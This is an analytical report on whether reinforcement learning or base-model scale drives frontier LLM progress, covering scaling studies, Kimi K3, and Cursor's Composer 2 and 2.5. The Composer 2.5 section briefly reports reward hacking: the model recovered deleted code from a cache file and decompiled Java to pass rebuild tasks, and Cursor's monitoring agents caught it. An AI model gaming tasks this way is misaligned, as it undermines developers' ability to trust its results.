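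RL changes only a few tokens, but they can redirect everything after them. With the inserted tokens, the base's answers almost doubled in length, to about 6,200 tokens. The base couldn't make these choices on its own. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening word but inserted the base's own first choice at the later positions, the score reached only 14.7%. They also tried a sampling method that favours answers the base already considers likely. It helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME, at least with answers limited to 8,192 tokens. So RL does more than exaggerate the base's existing preferences. But the experiment can't establish whether the better choices were new, because the inserted tokens came from a model that had already been through RL.

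The best-known case for new abilities is ProRL, a 2025 project in which the American chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model with RL for much longer than usual. Khatri and colleagues describe their own 7,400-step run as 3.5 times the size of ProRL's, which implies about 2,100 steps for ProRL, compared with 450 for the run in the table above. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), summarises this side's view that RL can lead a model to new solutions, given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. Yue and colleagues themselves left open whether much more RL would eventually take a model past its base. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also gives this side some support. Short RL runs mostly taught the model to put its answers in the right format, but another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the grading was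 lenient about format. This is single-attempt accuracy, though, so the gain could still come from problems the base would have solved with more attempts.

Long RL training could produce something new because the model can build on its earlier progress. The model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so it has to find its first correct answer to a problem by itself. But by then, earlier training may have made it much better than the base model. Suppose a solution needs ten unusual moves, and the base model makes each of them 10% of the time. It would produce the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the chance of each move to 90%, the model finds the whole solution 35% of the time. This is why a curriculum, in which the developer orders the tasks by difficulty, is attractive. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize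 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

Whether the ten-move solution counts as a new ability depends on the definition. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses "capability expansion" only for cases where the trained model solves a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. It counts any other improvement as a gain in efficiency. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so even a jump from one in ten billion to 35% is a gain in efficiency under that definition, although it would be as good as a new ability for a developer trying to catch up.

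A limit of a few hundred attempts is more useful in practice. By that standard, short RL runs on small models add little that is new, and the survey's middle position seems the most plausible: RL mainly improves reliability on tasks the base can already do, and can add abilities near the edge of what the base can do. There is little evidence for the models that matter most here. Most of these experiments use short mathematics problems and models with a few billion parameters, whereas Cognition trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model to work on software for hours at a time.

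### How far more computing goes

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the gains from RL grow with computing. They found that the pass rate R, measured on problems kept out of training, follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the computing used so far and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the pass rate is 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours. Each doubling then adds less than the one before, bringing the pass rate to 47% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 8,000 and 56% after 16,000.

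The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half, so a developer can use a shorter run to estimate whether a longer one is worth paying for. The performance ceiling also depends on the training method. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while changes such as reordering the training problems mostly affected how fast the model approached it. A larger model had a higher ceiling, which is one reason the base model's size still matters.

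The gains level off, but each ceiling applies only to one model, method and set of problems. The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. It can't predict what happens if the developer writes harder or more varied tasks. Cognition credits such tasks for most of SWE-2 Flash's improvement during RL.

Computing power may become the tighter limit. Khatri and colleagues report that RL computing grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar amount from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that o3's RL took about 10% as much computing as its pretraining, and that the share for Grok 4 was between 10% and 100%. When RL uses 4% as much computing as pretraining, as it did for R1-Zero, a developer can multiply it by ten and raise total computing by only about a third. Another tenfold increase would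 more than triple the total. Laboratories could therefore scale up RL quickly at first, but they can't keep up that pace unless their total computing grows as fast.

### The frontier's faster pace

Frontier progress sped up at about the time laboratories began to use RL heavily. Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to the reasoning and non-reasoning models that set new records on the ECI. The non-reasoning record rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning record has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024. The reasoning line also started almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line, a sudden jump equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate.

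The gains can't all be credited to RL, because other things changed too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that within the same few months laboratories also began to use more computing power for each answer, and models began to write out their reasoning before answering. Training runs also grew, from about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total for GPT-4 to 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, by Epoch's estimates. Because Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, any improvement in pretraining since then also makes the trend line for reasoning models steeper.

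Epoch AI earlier estimated that progress sped up from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The method probably explains the early date, which would otherwise suggest that RL was not the cause. Epoch fitted a single line with one bend and no jumps. The two newer trend lines, extended backwards, cross in about February 2024, so a line that can't jump has to bend well before September to fit the same scores.

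The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found it in three of four measures, all of which rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch suggests recent RL training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the first reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

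## What the scale of the base model decides

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares models built on many different bases, whereas experiments on reinforcement learning usually keep one base model and vary the training. It examines how the scores of the best post-trained versions change as the pretraining compute of the base increases. If post-training could fully make up for a small base, the best scores would be about the same at every level of compute.

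### The best score for a given amount of pretraining

About 5,000 of the results come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues themselves tested about 2,400 more models released between April 2024 and March 2026. Developers fine-tuned many of these models from a few dozen popular bases, so one base can appear hundreds of times.

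For each base they estimated the pretraining compute, C, in FLOP. They then fitted a curve to each benchmark's 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of the models at a given level of compute exceed:

98th-percentile score = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + b × log₁₀ C)))

The curve starts near y₀ and levels off near y₀ + L, while a and b set where it rises and how steeply. Suppose y₀ is 10%, L is 50%, b is 1.5 and the curve is halfway up at 10²³ FLOP. The score is then 35% at 10²³ FLOP, 51% at 10²⁴, 58% at 10²⁵ and 59% at 10²⁶.

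To find the 98th percentile, the fitting procedure penalizes each point a model scores above the curve 49 times as heavily as each point a model scores below it. The total penalty is lowest when about one model in fifty is above the curve. Using only the single best model would be simpler but would give too much weight to outliers. For example, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B that its developer named "Benchmaxx" scored 83% on a reasoning test, while the next-best version scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why, but training on the test questions could produce such a result.

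At 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2, the fitted curves give these scores:

| Benchmark | 98th-percentile score |
|---|---|
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH, mixed reasoning problems | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro, academic knowledge | 56% |
| MATH Level 5, hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR, reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 42% |

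A curve like this is useful for planning only if it still holds for later models. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, fitted the curves to one period and checked them against the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models above the old curve was within two percentage points of the expected 2%. On mathematics, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more newer models than expected scored above it. Most of these periods lasted only three months, so the test was fairly easy to pass. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves extend the check to March 2026, and the main exceptions among them were also in mathematics.

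The highest mathematics scores for models of a given size have risen sharply. In a separate fit based on model size and date, the 98th-percentile score of a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Pretraining a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. The table gives 54% for mathematics at that amount of compute, but it pools models from different periods, so this figure is probably far too low for a model made today.

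Leaked test questions could explain some of the rise. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the 2025 AIME contest did better on its problems than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would predict. Across 90 models they found a small advantage that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). But this check can't detect leaks of the older MATH questions, which were public before any of those models came out.

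### What scale gives a model that post-training doesn't

Zhang and colleagues also compared the curves with the scores of base models without post-training. These models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and IFEval, where post-training made a large difference. This suggests that pretraining determines how much knowledge a model has, and post-training trains it to use that knowledge. DeepSeek-R1's results fit this well. It matched o1 in mathematics but scored 17 points lower on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts.

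The leaderboard's grading method exaggerates this contrast, though. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and MuSR, the grading software checks which of the listed answers the model gives the highest probability, without letting it reason first. On mathematics and IFEval, the model writes out a full answer. Learning to reason at length therefore helps least on the first four tests, which are the ones with stable limits. DeepSeek let its models reason before answering, and R1 scored 12 points higher on GPQA Diamond than V3, which was built on the same base model.

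The finding is more convincing for plain recall. R1 could also reason at length on SimpleQA, yet it gained only five points over V3. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast among frontier models whose pretraining compute is known, many of them closed. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose with compute, while scores on two mathematics tests showed no clear relationship with it. This comparison covers far fewer models, but they are more like the ones a follower has to beat.

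### New fine-tuning on old bases

One comparison in the study bears especially closely on whether fine-tuning can replace a new base. Zhang and colleagues divided the models released after the leaderboard closed into two groups. One group used bases already on the leaderboard, so their developers could apply up to a year of newer post-training methods to old models. The other group came from new model families.

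On nearly every test, fine-tuned versions of the old base models stayed within the old limits. The notable exceptions were in hard mathematics, where the models that exceeded the limit appear to come from new families. The mathematics limit also rose mainly for models with a lot of pretraining compute, and smaller models showed little sign of a general improvement. So a year of better methods did not let developers get much more out of the old base models, at least on these tests.

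But new families differ from old ones in more than compute. Their developers may have used better pretraining data, including the worked reasoning that DeepSeek thinks prepared V3's base for RL. They also often do the post-training themselves, with far more money than someone fine-tuning an old Llama model at home. The comparison can't separate the effects of compute, data and post-training.

All the data are observational, so the curves show what developers have achieved, not the most they could achieve. Companies with more compute also tend to have better data and more experienced engineers, but in the curves the whole difference appears as an effect of compute. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new type of training could raise the limits without any extra pretraining. Most of the models are also small. The largest bases in common use on the leaderboard have about 70 billion parameters,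 and versions of Llama 3 8B alone account for 633 entries. Few of those developers had anything like Cognition's tasks or computing budget. The study is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make an old base as capable as a new one, but it provides little evidence about what large-scale RL can do with a base like Kimi K3's.

### GPT-4.5 and the smaller reasoning models

OpenAI tried the opposite approach in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, which had a very large base but no training to reason at length. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* reports that Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, described the project as "aiming for another 10x jump" in scale. No single computing cluster was big enough, so OpenAI spread the training across several. The company charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices.

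A tenfold increase over GPT-4 would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A comment under the forum post *How to update if pre training is dead* gives a higher estimate, 100 to 200 times the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of Kimi K2. DeepSeek-R1's base took about as much pretraining as K2, so GPT-4.5 probably had somewhere between 60 and 200 times as much as R1. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-4.5 can be set beside DeepSeek's for R1:

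| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.8% | 36.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 30.1% | 62.5% |

The model with the much smaller base and reasoning training scored far higher in mathematics, about the same in science, and answered less than half as many questions about obscure facts correctly. These two models are near the frontier, and they show the same division that Zhang and colleagues found.

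GPT-4.5 also seems to have disappointed OpenAI at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believes OpenAI considered it worse than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is an outsider's view of what OpenAI thought, but if it is right, reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.6 Sonnet was not a reasoning model either.

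OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-5, in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch thinks the new reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, though the saving varies between benchmarks. In its example, a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The estimate covers only the final training run, while OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

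OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training, but Epoch suggests that it didn't have time. Every attempt at a task takes more compute with a larger model, and so does every experiment to find which training methods work. OpenAI also needed more good tasks than it had. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and a smaller base let OpenAI release a better model sooner.

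This matters for followers because a company with a larger base can make the same tenfold saving. A developer can use better post-training to overtake a rival whose larger base hasn't had it yet, as DeepSeek overtook GPT-4.5 in mathematics. Once the rival gives its base the same training, the difference between the bases counts again.

### What the leading laboratories build on

DeepSeek published the base it used for R1, but OpenAI has not disclosed the bases of o1, o3 or GPT-5, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates the sizes of o1 and o3 from how fast OpenAI's service produces tokens, since larger models are usually slower. Epoch AI estimates that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each used less than three times the training compute of GPT-4, which was two years older. The forum post *Notes and updates on GPT 5* describes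 GPT-5 as a set of models with a router, not a brand-new base.

OpenAI therefore probably got much of its progress in late 2024 and 2025 from further training on bases of modest size. It is harder to tell whether it reused its old bases. Compute and speed can show that a base is no larger than before, but OpenAI could also have pretrained a new base of the same size on better data.

Epoch expected this period to be short, because developers could scale up post-training with little extra compute only while it remained a small share of total training compute. It therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

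What is publicly known about the bases of 2026 is consistent with a return to larger models, but it is mostly rumour. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, collected the figures in circulation that July:

| Model | Reported total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 | about 1.5 trillion | a remark by Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, that probably refers to these models |
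| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | about 3 trillion | outside estimates |
| Claude Mythos | about 10 trillion | rumour |

scaling01 also writes that OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX AI were working on models of about 10 trillion parameters, and presumed that GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 would be in that class. Other guesses differ widely. In thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, the possible range for Claude Opus extends to about 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice the figure in the table. Total parameters are also a poor guide to the compute of a mixture of experts.

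Even if the rumours are right, larger base models may not have caused the biggest jumps. scaling01 sees two breaks in the trend over the past five years: the first reasoning models in 2024 and the improvement in agents with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. scaling01 thinks neither had to do with model size. This fits the evidence on o1, but it is harder to check for Opus 4.5 because Anthropic has not published the size of that model or its predecessors.

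### Why Moonshot built a larger base

Moonshot has been much more open about Kimi K3 and why it didn't just keep post-training K2. Its technical report argues that open-model developers had made quick progress with RL while their bases stayed at around 1 trillion parameters. According to genaiassembling's summary in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the argument is that developers who apply ever better post-training to bases of similar size will end up with similar models, and the strongest closed models will pull further ahead. Moonshot has an interest in saying this because it has a new 2.8-trillion-parameter model. But it also paid for the larger base, which is better evidence of what it believed than the argument alone.

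Moonshot has made its models more efficient as well as larger. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 means K3's design and training methods reach the same loss on text kept out of training with about 40% of the compute. K3 also uses 3.2 times as many active parameters as K2. If Moonshot had pretrained K3 on the same 15.5 trillion tokens as K2, the run would have taken about 10²⁵ FLOP, equivalent to about eight times K2's pretraining compute after allowing for the better methods. K3's actual compute was probably higher, because developers usually train larger models on more text. At 10²⁵ FLOP, K3's pretraining would still have used about a twentieth of the compute in the lower estimate for GPT-4.5.

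The post-training was ambitious too. Moonshot used RL to train nine specialist models, one for each combination of three fields (general tasks, general agents and coding agents) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained a single model to imitate all nine. During training and testing, Moonshot created more than 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments where the model carries out tasks.

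A better base model and more RL also reinforce each other. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a higher ceiling on RL performance, and Cursor has reported a link between a base model's loss and the reward it later reaches in RL. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the reason for scaling models up was that earlier ones "weren't smart enough" for RL from human feedback to work on them (quoted by tmychow).

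Part of the reason is that RL needs at least one success to learn from. Suppose a developer allows 16 attempts per task, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. A base model that solves a hard task 0.1% of the time has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in those 16 attempts. A base model that solves it 1% of the time has a 15% chance, so it can start learning from the task much sooner. However, the same budget buys fewer attempts from K3 than from K2.

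DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion per token, less than half as many as K3. According to genaiassembling, DeepSeek concentrated on processing very long inputs more efficiently. Both companies built larger base models than before, but Moonshot accepted much more computation per token.

Commentators disagree about how much of K3's improvement came from its size. thezvi thinks size explains many of the gains, and puts K3's post-training closer to the frontier than its pretraining. He cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the quality of K3's pretraining was about eight months behind. Greenblatt based this on how well the model does mathematics without writing out its reasoning, which excludes much of the benefit of reasoning training. His estimate relies on one type of task, but that task measures the base model more directly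 than a general index does.

Preliminary results on the Epoch Capabilities Index placed K3 on the existing trend for Chinese models, according to thezvi, and scaling01 calculated its score at about 155.5, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Moonshot had nearly tripled the total size of its model, improved its efficiency and expanded its RL, and together these changes roughly kept it on trend. That suggests a larger base had become necessary to keep pace. Moonshot may not be able to repeat the increase in model size soon, as thezvi expects that to take a while.

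## Fine-tuned open models against the frontier

In March 2026, four months before Moonshot released the larger Kimi K3, Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model it built by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and scores 36.0 on Cursor's own test. Composer 2 scores 61.3, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9.

Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership. Kimi K2.5 was a strong starting point, since it outscored all other open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates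 Its Own Workforce*.

### What Cursor wanted from a base

Cursor compared three open models before it trained anything. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the results:

| Model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | State-tracking error (lower is better) | Total loss on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
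| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

The knowledge test consists of questions that earlier Composer models could answer only by searching the web or reading a library's source code. In the state-tracking test, a model must reproduce a file after a long series of edits. The last column measures how well each model predicts Cursor's private codebase, which none of them should have seen in training.

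Kimi K2.5 won only the first test. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, wrote on X that it was the strongest on perplexity tests, another way of expressing the loss. But DeepSeek V3.2's loss in the table is about 15% lower, which doesn't fit his explanation. According to the technical report, Cursor chose Kimi for its general performance and its efficiency on the company's systems.

Cursor tested the three models for knowledge and an understanding of code, which RL is less likely to supply. It deliberately ignored how well they worked as coding agents, because RL can change that drastically. Moonshot had already post-trained the weights it published, so Cursor, like Cognition, also inherited some of Moonshot's work on agents.

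### Continued pretraining on code

Cursor first continued pretraining on data that was mostly code. It used most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained for a shorter time on sequences of 256,000, and finished with a little supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The loss on Cursor's codebase fell in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training, so each equal improvement took more training than the last.

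To test whether a lower loss leads to a better agent, Cursor used a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It made three versions with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, fine-tuned each on the same small data set, and then trained each with an identical RL run. Versions with a lower loss had a higher reward after the same number of RL steps.

In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush concludes that better base knowledge reliably produces a better agent. The results suggest this, but they consist of only three data points from one small model. The experiment also compares rewards after a fixed number of steps, so it can't show whether versions with less pretraining have a lower maximum reward or just need more steps to reach the same one.

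### RL in the software that customers use

Cursor then trained the model in its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. It ran a copy of its production system during training so that tools such as code search would work as they do for customers. The practice tasks resembled customers' requests, and Cursor selected harder ones as training went on.

The algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, as DeepSeek's did for R1, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose four attempts are all correct and earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, because the last was slightly long-winded. Dividing by the standard deviation would give the last attempt an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it were the only wrong answer. Without the division, its advantage is −0.0075, and the model barely changes.

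Long tasks need more text than the model can read at once, so it learned to stop, summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as to the work, so training tends to make summaries that lose important details less likely.

Cursor also penalised effort, so that the model would finish easy tasks quickly. If *x* is a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns, the penalty is

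penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

With invented values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty for the first 3 units of effort is 2 points, the same as for the 7 units from 8 to 15. Extra work therefore adds a large penalty on a task that takes a few steps but a small one on a task that already takes hundreds.

During RL, the average score rose, and so did the best-of-K score, which counts the best of K attempts at each task, much like pass@k. Cursor argues that RL therefore did more than make the model repeat solutions it could already find. Cursor also never trained on the same task twice. Repetition was a weakness of the experiments that found the opposite, and the run by Yue and colleagues went through its problems about 29 times.

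But the size of K matters a great deal. In the earlier example, where RL made a model reliable on 60 problems but unable to solve the other 40, the best-of-8 score would rise from 34% to 60%, and the loss would show only at a much larger K. Cursor's result is encouraging because it comes from a large model and realistic tasks, but it doesn't establish whether RL created new abilities.

### How close Composer 2 came

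Cursor compared the finished model with its base and with the leading closed models. Where the table gives two scores, the model's developer reported the second. The first comes from Cursor's harness, except for Claude Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from the official leaderboard and uses Anthropic's harness.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
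| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 closed about 90% of the gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4. Cursor built this test from its own engineers' coding sessions. The tasks have short, vague instructions, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the SWE-bench tests. CursorBench is therefore probably a better guide to what Cursor's customers need. But Composer 2 was trained on very similar tasks in the same harness, which put the other models at a disadvantage.

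Composer 2's gain is much less impressive on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software in several programming languages. In Cursor's harness, it scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5, but that is only 0.7 points above the score Moonshot reports in its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Moonshot used a different setup, so neither comparison is perfect. Most of the 8.6-point gain could come from Composer 2 having learned to use Cursor's tools.

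The improvement on Terminal-Bench is harder to dismiss. Composer 2 scores 14.4 points above its base in Cursor's harness and 10.9 points above Moonshot's figure for the base. How far it trails the frontier is less certain. GPT-5.4 leads it by 4.8 points in Cursor's harness, where GPT-5.4 got no credit for five tasks it refused, but by 13.4 points on OpenAI's figure.

Composer 2 also scored far higher than its base model, Kimi K2.5, in an outside test. The developers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, test coding agents on tasks that use it. In their results of 6 April 2026, Kimi K2.5 solved 18% of the tasks within four attempts, while Composer 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved 57%. Each model ran in a different harness. When the agents could read the framework's documentation, Kimi K2.5 rose to 46%, Composer 2 to 71% and Opus 4.6 to 75%. Composer 2's lead over Kimi K2.5 therefore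 fell from 39 points to 25, which suggests that some of the lead came from knowing the framework better.

Composer 2 did worse in other independent tests. In May, Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) reported that it scored 48 on the firm's Coding Agent Index, while the leading agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 66 and 65. Composer 2 solved only 12% of one set of hard software tasks in the index. Part of the gap exists because the rival models were newer, but the results make it doubtful that Composer 2 had matched the frontier across coding as a whole.

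### Three-quarters of the compute

Cursor defended its contribution by saying that most of the computing was its own. Dataconomy quotes Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, as saying that only about "1/4 of the compute spent on the final model came from the base". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports this as a quarter of the pretraining, but Robinson's figure also includes RL.

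The number of tokens behind Kimi K2.5 gives a rough idea of the scale. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, report pretraining the original model on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot then continued from a nearly finished copy of it with about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. For roughly 30 trillion tokens in all, the usual rule gives

6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

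If the base model accounted for a quarter of the total compute, training Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, of which Cursor supplied about 1.7 × 10²⁵. Cursor's share alone would be close to Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. By comparison, the RL run for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used less than 4% as much compute as pretraining its base model.

This estimate is probably too high. If Cursor had spent all 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on continued pretraining, it would have needed about 90 trillion tokens, far more than Moonshot used for the base. If it had spent them all on RL, at two operations per active parameter to generate each token and six to train on it, the model would have generated and trained on almost 70 trillion tokens of attempts. Robinson may have been counting GPU time or money instead of arithmetic operations. GPUs do much less arithmetic per hour when a model is generating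 text than when it is pretraining, so an RL run can use a lot of GPU time but relatively few FLOP.

Composer 2 is a fine-tuned model in the literal sense that Cursor trained existing weights further. But by Robinson's account, Cursor used three times as much compute on the model as Moonshot had, which is more than the small adjustment that "fine-tuned" suggests. Composer 2 is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning with little compute can approach the frontier. It also isn't a clear exception to the limits that Zhang and colleagues found for a given amount of pretraining, because Cursor also did some pretraining itself.

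Robinson's ratio also implies that Cursor's compute bill for the final model would have been about a third higher if it had paid for the same pretraining itself instead of using a free base. Cursor would also have had to collect the data, run the failed experiments and wait for the result. Avoiding that work and delay could easily have been worth more to Cursor than the compute it saved.

### Composer 2.5

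Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again as the base for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model was by then solving most of its training problems and had little left to learn from them. Cursor therefore used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working program without breaking anything else. The model then has to rebuild the feature, and the program's original tests check the result.

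The model found ways to cheat on some of these tasks. It once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor caught this cheating with monitoring agents, but a developer who missed it would have been training the model to look for leaked answers.

Cursor also added a way to correct individual mistakes. When an attempt contains hundreds of tool calls, one bad call hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a list of available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that turn. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. This step doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher, because the probabilities it learns to match come from the same model with the hint.

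Artificial Analysis scored Composer 2.5 at 62 on its Coding Agent Index, 14 points above Composer 2 and third among the agents it had tested. Nearly all the improvement came from one of the three tests:

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, difficult software tasks | 12% | 47% |
| Terminal-Bench v2, command-line work | 64% | 66% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA, questions about code | 69% | 72% |

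Composer 2 averages 48 across the three tests, and Composer 2.5 averages 62. Without the first test, the average would have risen by only two or three points. The 35-point jump on that test is a real success, since the test is difficult and Cursor didn't write it, and it put Composer 2.5 about level with Claude Opus 4.7 on that test. But the test covers one kind of coding work, so the jump isn't evidence of a general advance.

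Cursor's own figures put the model a little closer to the frontier. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it scored 63.2% on CursorBench, behind Opus 4.7 (64.8%) and GPT-5.5 (64.3%) at their highest reasoning settings. It scored higher than both at their default settings, where Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.2%. *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* (AI Insight Log) gives Cursor's Terminal-Bench 2.0 score as 69.3%, three points above what Artificial Analysis measured.

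The clearer advantage was price. Artificial Analysis paid $0.07 per task for the standard version of Composer 2.5 and $0.44 for the fast one. The two agents that scored higher cost $4.10 and $4.82. A customer willing to give up three or four points on the index could therefore save at least 89%.

According to Artificial Analysis, Cursor attributed about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute to its own training. Composer 2.5 has the same base model as Composer 2. If the base model's 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP make up the other 15%, Cursor's own training used about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly double the estimate for Composer 2. As with Composer 2, it is unclear what Cursor included in its figure.

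Newer models soon caught up. In the latest Next.js results, which include models from the autumn, Composer 2.5 solves 82% of the tasks. GLM 5.2, an open model tested as its Chinese developer released it, also solves 82%, and Kimi K3 solves 86%. Five agents built on closed models solve all the tasks. Artificial Analysis has since replaced two of the three tests in its index with its own versions of FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.1, so a score of 62 from May can't be compared with current scores.

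### Cursor's move to its own base

Cursor was already planning to stop depending on Moonshot. When it released Composer 2.5, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later reported that the new model would be similar in size to Claude Opus and GPT and would handle tasks other than coding.

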